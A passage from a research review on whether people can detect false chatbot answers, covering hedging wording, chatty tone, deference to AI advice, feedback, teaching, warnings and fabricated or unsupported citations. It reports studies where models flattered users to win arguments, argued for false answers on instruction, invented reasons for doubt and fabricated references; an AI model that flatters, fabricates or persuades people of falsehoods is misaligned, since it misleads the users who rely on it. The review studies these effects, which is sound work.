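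One example in the paper shows how artificial the wording could be. The question was what two carts have in common just after one hits the other and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to mention that it wasn't sure, it made up a reason for doubt, just as models make up reasons for confidence. It said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together.

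The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. They set two thresholds on that confidence. For answers below the lower threshold, they kept only the ratings from people who had seen the "not sure" wording. For answers above the upper threshold, they kept only the ratings of the "sure" wording, and for those in between, the ratings of "somewhat sure". With the wording matched, people's confidence came closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the second improvement was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM2.

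Hedging is the clearest case of a style that can raise or lower readers' sensitivity to errors, depending on whether the hedges match the accuracy of the answers. But no participant used a chatbot whose hedges always matched in this way. Participants saw hedges on both good and bad answers, and might have paid more or less attention to them after learning whether they were reliable. The models are also several years old.

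Matching the wording improved participants' judgement but not the accuracy of their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose an option after seeing the model's choice, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of those cases and the model was right in 39%. A person who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the correct one. In real work the warning would be more useful, because the user could look the answer up or leave the claim out.

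### Friendly and conversational answers

Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reported on a Purdue University study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. More than half of the answers contained misleading information, and 77% were wordier than human ones. People trusted the answers anyway, partly because they found them polite and articulate. Because politeness, length and polish occurred together, the study could not show which of them mattered.

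A later experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied only the conversational tone, according to Penn State University's account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one of several sample prompts and received false information in a more or less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

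People who received the more conversational version found the information more credible, even when it was absurd. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A chatty answer made people less likely to think of the assistant this way, but seeming more human does not make an assistant's medical claims more accurate.

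The experiment also tested four ways of presenting a check on the information:

- no option to check
- an icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people could click to check it
- a button that they had to click before going on

The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so a fall in trust among those who had to click would be stronger evidence that checking itself changed their minds.

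Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results cannot show whether the conversational style made participants more inclined to believe any answer (a shift in bias) or less able to tell true answers from false ones (reduced sensitivity). The same is true of the button's effect. Skilled prompting could not make a difference either, because participants picked their prompts from a list.

Warmth may have a similar effect when people have better ways to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. A warm style made them agree more often with the chatbot's incorrect answers. Whether they checked depended on the person, as some always did and others never did. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, although this may be because careful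 people both consult more sources and make fewer mistakes.

However, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin's *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* found that people taking a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help were less susceptible to its hallucinations when it was polite. Politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different things. A polite assistant might, for example, present its answer as a suggestion, which leaves more room to disagree. On present evidence, a conversational or warm tone can increase belief in false answers, but not every kind of friendliness does.

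### When an available answer replaces "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer a question. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose advice was nearly always wrong.

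The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would have to guess. When the model was asked what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, it answered a 2007 Fiat 500, but she drives a 2008 Toyota Aygo.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the first one. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

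In the other three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeat, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
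| Repeat, money and a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, money and a reminder at each question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time across the three experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions they would have skipped. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give too little weight to advice from others, so this much deference is unusual.

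The first of these three experiments also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, the average was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, it was 75.9, although they got only 10% right. If the scale is read as a percentage, average overconfidence rose from about 2 points to about 66.

That confidence helps to explain why the money didn't bring back "I don't know". When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering pays only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering would have seemed like a good bet to many of them. But the averages for the repeat experiment imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents.

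Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often, and those with AI got more answers right. In the two experiments with a reminder at each question, they also declined more often. This suggests that some participants could have resisted the advice all along but had little reason to try. The improvement was small compared with the harm the advice did.

The scoring may have slightly exaggerated that harm. For the question about Monica, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, so an unaided participant could earn the point with a vague guess, while someone who copied the more specific "Fiat 500" from the model would have lost it. This affects only some of the questions and cannot account for most of the gap.

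A more serious limit is that the advice was almost always wrong, so the experiments cannot separate sensitivity from bias. The fall in "I don't know" answers does look like people lowered their threshold for answering. Deferring to a stronger model might have been sensible. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others. Claude cited an online database of cars in films for its wrong answer, which would have made that error more convincing.

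Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers how certain people need to be before they respond. They acknowledge other explanations, such as trust in AI or the feeling that committing to an answer is easier when one is already on the screen. Length is unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers told the model to answer briefly. Whether fluency is the cause remains uncertain, because every participant with AI saw the model's normal prose. A test would need to show some participants only the bare answer, "Fiat 500". If they stopped saying "I don't know" just as readily, the presence of an answer would matter more than its fluency.

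## Whether feedback, experience and teaching improve users' judgement

People who accept fluent falsehoods might learn to doubt them with practice. The view that prompting skill carries over to spotting hallucinations assumes that regular users learn where a model fails. On the over-trust view, a run of good answers should make users less careful. If detection depends on knowledge and checking, practice should help only when something outside the chat shows users which answers were wrong.

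### Learning from an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what people learn about an adviser over five conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct.

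On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
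|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, participants unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, participants unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participants sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participants sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5, participants sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human adviser, participants sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

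People followed a reliable model more than an unreliable one when they received feedback. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance). The third experiment is the best evidence for this because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not.

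But these figures measure how much people trusted an adviser, not how well they spotted false answers. In the third experiment, the final advice was always false, and the 67% who followed the reliable model gave up a correct answer. Participants had been 95% sure of that answer on average. Feedback had correctly taught them that the model was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when its advice was false.

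Feedback mainly changed what signal-detection theory calls response bias, making people more willing to accept answers from a good adviser and to reject answers from a bad one. The first experiment shows this most directly, because the final advice was true for about half of the participants and false for the rest. Participants switched to the advised answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true, so even with feedback they showed no sign of telling true advice from false.

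Being confident in their own answer did help participants tell when the model was wrong. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model's record gave no clue to whether its current answer was right. Among participants who were 50% confident, the model persuaded 83% when its answer was true and 82% when it was false. Among those who were 90% confident, it persuaded 77% when it was right and 60% when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. This fits the view that detection depends on subject knowledge, although confidence was a poor guide to knowledge here. The questions were deliberately hard, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

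Conversation also seems to have exposed some errors. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, participants without feedback switched to the answer the model argued for 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Other participants, who saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer, switched 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. Discussing an answer can therefore help people judge it, at least when they already have a firm opinion, which is a premise of the case for prompting skill. The study did not measure how skilfully participants questioned the model.

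People who resisted false answers in the early rounds were no warier of the same model in the last round. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as much. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. Similarly, a skilled prompter who corrects three errors in one session might still trust the fourth answer.

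The experiments give limited support to the idea that good experiences build too much trust. People sided with GPT-5 in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had any record, and in 90% of disagreements after it had given four correct answers, a rise that could be chance. A fairer comparison, in which the model was equally likely to be right both times, found a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned it in advance. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students whose first experiences were good accepted later recommendations with less scrutiny. On this evidence, good experiences can add to people's trust, but people already have much of that trust from the start.

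### Human advisers, flattery and effortful thinking

In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead of GPT-5. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had. Most recognised GPT-5 as an AI, but they could not reliably identify the humans, and those who mistook a human for an AI were not clearly easier to persuade. The difference is therefore probably due more to how the advisers argued than to a general preference for machines.

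GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and more accurate. Even when defending a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One human adviser wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. On the final question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The smaller gap for GPT-5 suggests that errors are harder to notice when a model defends them, although the difference between its gap and the human advisers' could be due to chance.

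Flattery may also have made the models more persuasive. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against their own. When a model flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else may explain the link. Flattery is also unlikely to be the main reason people believed the models, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5.

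People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher on this trait gave in about 4 percentage points less often. Resistance alone doesn't show good judgement, since a stubborn person may also reject good advice, but *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* found that need for cognition correlated with accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice (r = 0.37). Programming knowledge correlated just as strongly in that study. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

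The experiments were unusually difficult for participants because the model was set up to persuade them of falsehoods, which a chatbot that hallucinates usually isn't, and they earned nothing for being right. They also had only five conversations, while regular users have hundreds. Regular users may learn more as a result, depending on how often they find out that an answer was wrong.

### Where everyday use provides feedback

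Jones and colleagues expect clear and immediate feedback to be rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they struggle to notice errors. Bad advice about diet, money or a career may take years to show its effects, and by then many other things could explain the result. A rejected job applicant seldom learns whether the chatbot's covering letter was the reason. Some questions, such as why a friendship ended, never get a definite answer.

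Programming is one of the exceptions, because a program that calls an invented function usually stops with an error message when it reaches that line. Looking up a link or reference also gives quick feedback. But running a program catches only some errors, since code can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong average. To catch that, the programmer needs a test with a known answer.

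How much prompting experience teaches users about a model's mistakes could depend on their work. A programmer who revises prompts all day also sees which answers fail when the code runs. Someone who uses a chatbot to write about history may revise just as often, but to correct tone and coverage, and no error message appears when a date is wrong. The writer could become as skilled at prompting as the programmer without learning much about the model's mistakes.

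How much feedback users get also depends on how often they check answers. People who never check, like some of those in Yazan and colleagues' study, can use a chatbot for years without finding out what they missed. Checking only suspicious answers can also mislead users, though less obviously. Suppose a user checks 20 odd-looking answers and finds that 10 are false, but leaves 200 convincing answers unchecked, of which another 10 are false. Every error the user knows about was in an odd-looking answer, so their instincts seem to work perfectly, although they have missed half of the errors.

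In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 18% of users said they had never come across a hallucination, but some of them may have done so without noticing. One user who was unsure said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

### Lessons about hallucination

Teaching might make up for the lack of feedback by telling people in advance where models fail. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations at a US university's June 2025 summer course for secondary-school students. The lesson explained why a model lacks information about events after its training data ends, why it invents references and why it tends to agree with the user. It also taught students to use web search and check answers against other sources.

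Before the lesson, all 19 students in the study agreed that language models can be inaccurate, but few could explain when or why. Only one mentioned that a model's knowledge stops at a certain date, compared with 16 after the lesson. The number who could describe how models come to invent references rose from 3 to 18.

Their behaviour changed less consistently. Before and after the lesson, the students did two tasks that often lead models to hallucinate. One was to answer questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had performed in Chicago on her latest tour. Before the lesson, nine students accepted at least one answer from a model without checking it, and only one did so afterwards. Eight of the nine students who got something wrong the first time got everything right the second time, although the second test had two questions instead of four.

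The other task was to find ten links supporting one side of a debate. The number of students who submitted at least one nonexistent source fell only from seven to four. Three of those four had checked their answers about current events, so they knew how to check but did not do so for this task.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. The class went over the answers to the first current-events questions, and four students said they had changed their approach because the model had misled them. "Last time, LLM lied to me," one wrote. But nobody told the students which of their links were broken. The tasks also differed in effort, because one web search can settle a question about a concert, while ten links must each be checked separately. With 19 students and no comparison group, the study can't separate these explanations or show how much the lesson itself contributed.

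It also does not show that the students became better at recognising false answers. On the current-events task, many of them switched from asking the model first to using a search engine. That is a good way to avoid hallucinations, but it does not require them to judge what a model has written. The lesson improved verification more than sensitivity, as we would expect if detection depends on checking.

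*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, July 2026) reports on an exercise for 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done poorly without the chatbot gained the most from it.

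Students whose rankings improved and students whose rankings got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because students rated how influential the chatbot was, not whether its influence was good. A student whose ranking got worse was right to say that the chatbot had influenced it. The results also don't show whether the lecture helped, because every student heard it.

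### What controlled tests of teaching show

Puppart and Aru (2025) measured both kinds of mistake in a randomised trial, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four right and four wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to prompt it, while the other 17 read only a brief introduction. The d′ values in the table are rough because they come from group averages.

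| | Full text | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct solutions | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Reading the full text roughly doubled how often students rejected correct solutions. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The text seems to have made students more doubtful in general without making them better at finding errors. The apparent drop in d′ may also be due to chance, since the trial was so small. Students who read the full text also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but their choices gave no evidence of this.

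Taking more time did not solve the problem either. Students who spent longer on the wrong solutions rejected more of them, but the same was true of the correct solutions. Even when students rejected a wrong solution, they found the right answer only about a third of the time.

A four-minute text is very weak teaching, though other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But longer training does not guarantee good judgement. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, bad advice still misled the 44 doctors after 20 hours of training.

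The two-hour workshop that Clerc and colleagues ran for French pupils had a clearer effect on whether they asked follow-up questions. Pupils in the workshop group asked the model a follow-up question 59.2% of the time after accepting an incomplete prompt, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Within the workshop group, pupils who asked follow-up questions more often also wrote better answers. The researchers suggest that the workshop may have done more to teach pupils to act on problems than to notice them. That would help with vague answers, but asking the same model a follow-up question is a poor way to check whether an answer is false.

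Some studies measure only attitudes. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 274 American adults either played the part of a language model in training or did a comparison activity. Those who did the role play rated their AI literacy higher afterwards (55.2 against 51.4), but trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. The paper suggests that this was because both activities discussed AI's limitations. Neither the higher self-ratings nor the lower trust shows that participants got better at spotting hallucinations.

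Training can raise sensitivity in a different task, telling AI-made images from real photographs. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts who took a 30-minute course improved from 72% to about 82% correct. Their accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, so the improvement did not come just from calling more images fake. But a teacher can point out visible flaws in some generated images. A course on hallucinations has much less to show people, because a false date looks exactly like a true one.

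Little of this evidence directly tests whether people can detect false text. A better trial would randomly assign people to a lesson and have them judge a mixture of true and false answers before and after it. Puppart and Aru came closest, but they tested their students only after the lesson, and on mathematical puzzles. A test on arbitrary facts would also need to let people look things up, because they could not learn from even a very good lesson whether a particular date is right.

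### General warnings

Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a notice of this kind on 419 people in the United States. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers written by GPT-3.5, six true, six with a subtle error and six with an obvious one. For example, a true answer said the Sun looks white from space, a subtly false one said pale violet and an obviously false one said neon green. About half the participants saw this warning with every answer.

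| Average accuracy rating, out of 5 | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle errors | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious errors | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so people became better at telling them apart. This is some of the best evidence that a general warning can do more than make people doubt all answers. However, the effect was small, and many readers already know enough about the Sun to doubt an answer that calls it violet. A warning may remind people to use what they know, but it can't help them recognise an invented court case if they lack the knowledge to do so.

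*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern. People who saw a standard warning answered 69% of questions correctly when the AI's output contained many hallucinations, compared with 56% of people without a warning, and 81% compared with 64% when it contained few. When there were no hallucinations, people with the warning scored slightly lower (97% against 100%). The reported test compares these two groups and a third, which saw warnings specific to each case, so it does not establish that the standard warning alone made a difference.

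Warnings do not always help. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with a health assistant, a warning icon by itself did not reduce trust in false information. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, published by the German research centre TRR 318, describes a 2025 study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI. Telling them to question every piece of advice hardly changed how they used it and tended to make their performance worse. They did notice when the advice got worse, and their trust fell. It did not fully recover when the advice improved, so people who have lost trust in a system may then rely on it too little.

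Jones and colleagues also warned participants in their first experiment that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically, yet 61% still followed a model that had just been wrong four times.

### Detailed messages about risk

A longer explanation might work better than a notice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for health information by randomly assigning 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual short disclaimer. The other four read cards about the risks of language models, with examples of conversations that had gone wrong. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

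The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45), and the health cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but made no difference for companionship.

The researchers had hoped the cards would also make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Confidence did not rise overall (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be chance). The effect depended on how much people knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two test questions rather than self-ratings. Without the cards, people who scored lowest trusted AI most and felt surest about when to rely on it. Among people with high scores, those who saw the cards were more confident than those who saw only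 the disclaimer. With the cards, people with low scores lost more trust but did not become more confident.

The evidence for a difference in confidence was fairly strong (p = 0.001). The evidence for a difference in trust was weaker (p = 0.033), and that difference may be due to chance, because the researchers ran at least ten tests of this kind. People who liked effortful thinking less tended to be less confident after reading the cards.

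Zhou and colleagues describe lower trust as a correction, particularly among people who knew little about AI. That is reasonable if those people had trusted it too much, but the study did not test whether anyone made better decisions. Participants did not have to identify false statements, so the results cannot show whether the cards helped them tell true statements from false ones or only made them more doubtful. Confidence about when to use AI is also a poor sign of judgement, since the least knowledgeable people were the most confident before they read the cards.

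Participants' comments show how a warning can fail even when people read it. Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some thought the examples did not apply to them because they used a better model or wrote better prompts. One blamed the AI's wrong assumptions on users who had not given it enough information. These are only a few comments, and the study did not measure anyone's prompting skill. But users who blame hallucinations on bad prompts have little reason to check the answers to prompts they think are good.

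## Whether citations help users catch fabricated answers

Teaching and general warnings have had modest effects, so some researchers would rather redesign the chatbot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) argue that people without much time or expertise will inevitably go by superficial signs of quality, such as fluency. They therefore want developers to judge explanations by whether people rely on them appropriately, as well as by how satisfying they are. They suggest giving accurate, relevant sources, perhaps above the explanation instead of below it, and highlighting places where an answer contradicts itself. They also call for research on improving people's understanding of language models, but a better design would also help people who never take a course or learn to prompt.

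One objection is that citations can create false assurance, because a numbered link looks like evidence whether or not the page behind it supports the claim. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which presents a way to improve models' citations, warns that citations can give a false sense of trust, because even a correctly cited passage may be wrong or misleading. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and expect that junk sources or broken links would not help and might make a bad answer look more trustworthy.

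### References that models write from memory

A model without web search writes references from memory, so the works it names may not exist. With web search, it can link to a page it has retrieved, which usually exists but may not support the claim.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply the missing reference in full. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the models named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references.

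The test was hard because fifty of the passages had carried a fabricated reference in print, so some of them may have no obvious real paper to cite. But the models also made many mistakes about papers that do exist. Even when a reference had a real title and a working identifier, the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically got the first author right and invented the others. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics, so a user who checked only that the identifier worked would have missed the error.

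Models cite real works more often when any suitable reference is acceptable. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5, again without search, for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers. They matched 78.3% of the references to real works at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. A further 12.4% at low effort and 6.8% at high effort had no close match, though those works may still exist. At high effort, the model's reasoning summaries also expressed more caution and mentioned checking more often. But at either effort level, summaries with more of this language did not consistently accompany better references, so users could not rely on them to identify the bad ones.

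The wording of a request also affects how often models fabricate references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models, mostly smaller ones, which fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references. Every model fabricated a larger share when Naser asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones, and the overall difference was 19 percentage points. In 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for references, the models gave no formal citations.

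Asking for sources can mislead users when the model can't search. The request can lead the model to invent references, which make the answer seem better supported to users who don't look them up, even though it is no more likely to be true.

Like the lawyers who filed invented court decisions, expert reviewers can miss invented references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a scan by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPTZero found 50 papers with at least one invented reference that peer reviewers had not flagged.

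The design of a tool can greatly reduce fabricated citations. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that when models chose their citations from a list of records, at most 1.2% of the citations matched none of the records, and five of the eleven models made no such errors. Search tools also reduce fabrication, though they don't always get the details right. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), tools from mid-2025 produced 641 references that a human reviewer had not found. Of these, 3% were invented and 64% were real works with some wrong details. ChatGPT Deep Research invented none, and 78% of its references were completely correct.

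### Links that do not support the claim

Language models can also invent web links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems, mostly from 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the links these systems gave probably never existed, since they did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The rate was 10.7% for deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and 4.8% for models with ordinary search.

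Software can largely solve this problem. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of links that did not work fell below 1%. Invented links also seem to be rare in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 of the users' prompts on recent models. Only 1% to 2% of the links were invented.

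Citations to pages that don't support the claim are a much bigger problem. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and used language models to compare each claim with the pages. The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Many of the other claims had support on a page cited elsewhere in the answer or on one the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support on any of these pages.

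Unsupported claims were less accurate on average, though some may still be true. ChatGPT's unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Misplaced citations can also mislead a careful reader, who may open the link beside a true claim, find nothing about it there and wrongly conclude that the model made it up.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A user who opens a link and glances at the headline therefore learns little about whether the claim is right. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the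 share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may be too pessimistic. The researchers treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including some the source may not have been meant to support. They also gave the model that judged relevance just the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the model that checked facts had a similar limit, it would have missed support further down. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that cutting sources short like this can inflate the rate of unsupported citations several times over.

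Many citations support only part of the claim they accompany. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of three open models on unsolved biomedical questions, 37.4% of the citations to real works supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it. Partial support may be the hardest problem for readers to notice, because the source looks right until they compare it closely with the claim.

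A more accurate model does not necessarily give better citations. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes the start-up Oumi's analysis of the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully back up rose from 37% to 56%. In an example from the Miami Herald about when the Bob Marley Museum opened, one link led to a travel blog with inexact information and another to a Wikipedia page that gave the founding year as both 1986 and 1987, so a user who opened both would still not have known the answer.

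The source may also have been written by a language model. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), a classifier judged 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 to be AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. Such pages can be accurate, but they are a weaker check on an answer because they may contain hallucinations too.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran two studies of how people use sources. In the first, 16 people each answered three questions in June 2024 with the help of ChatGPT-4o while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases. People ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those 13, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

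The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts. The researchers gave them examples, such as asking for sources, asking how confident ChatGPT was and telling it that it was wrong. Good prompters are supposed to catch errors this way, but in 44 of 47 cases people gave the same answer as before. In the other three they switched from a wrong answer to the right one, twice after ChatGPT had given the right answer itself. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the follow-up prompts made people more confident far more often than they corrected a mistake. However, the study is small, and people may have been reluctant to change their earlier answers.

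Sources seem to have helped more. Over both rounds, people gave the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of these they had checked its sources. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, for example, ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant noticed only after checking the sources. Prompting helped indirectly, because more people asked for sources in the second round, and ChatGPT provided them in 30 cases, up from 17 in the first. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

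The second study was a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions after seeing a response to each from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers varied whether a response came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources, which were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages.

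| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

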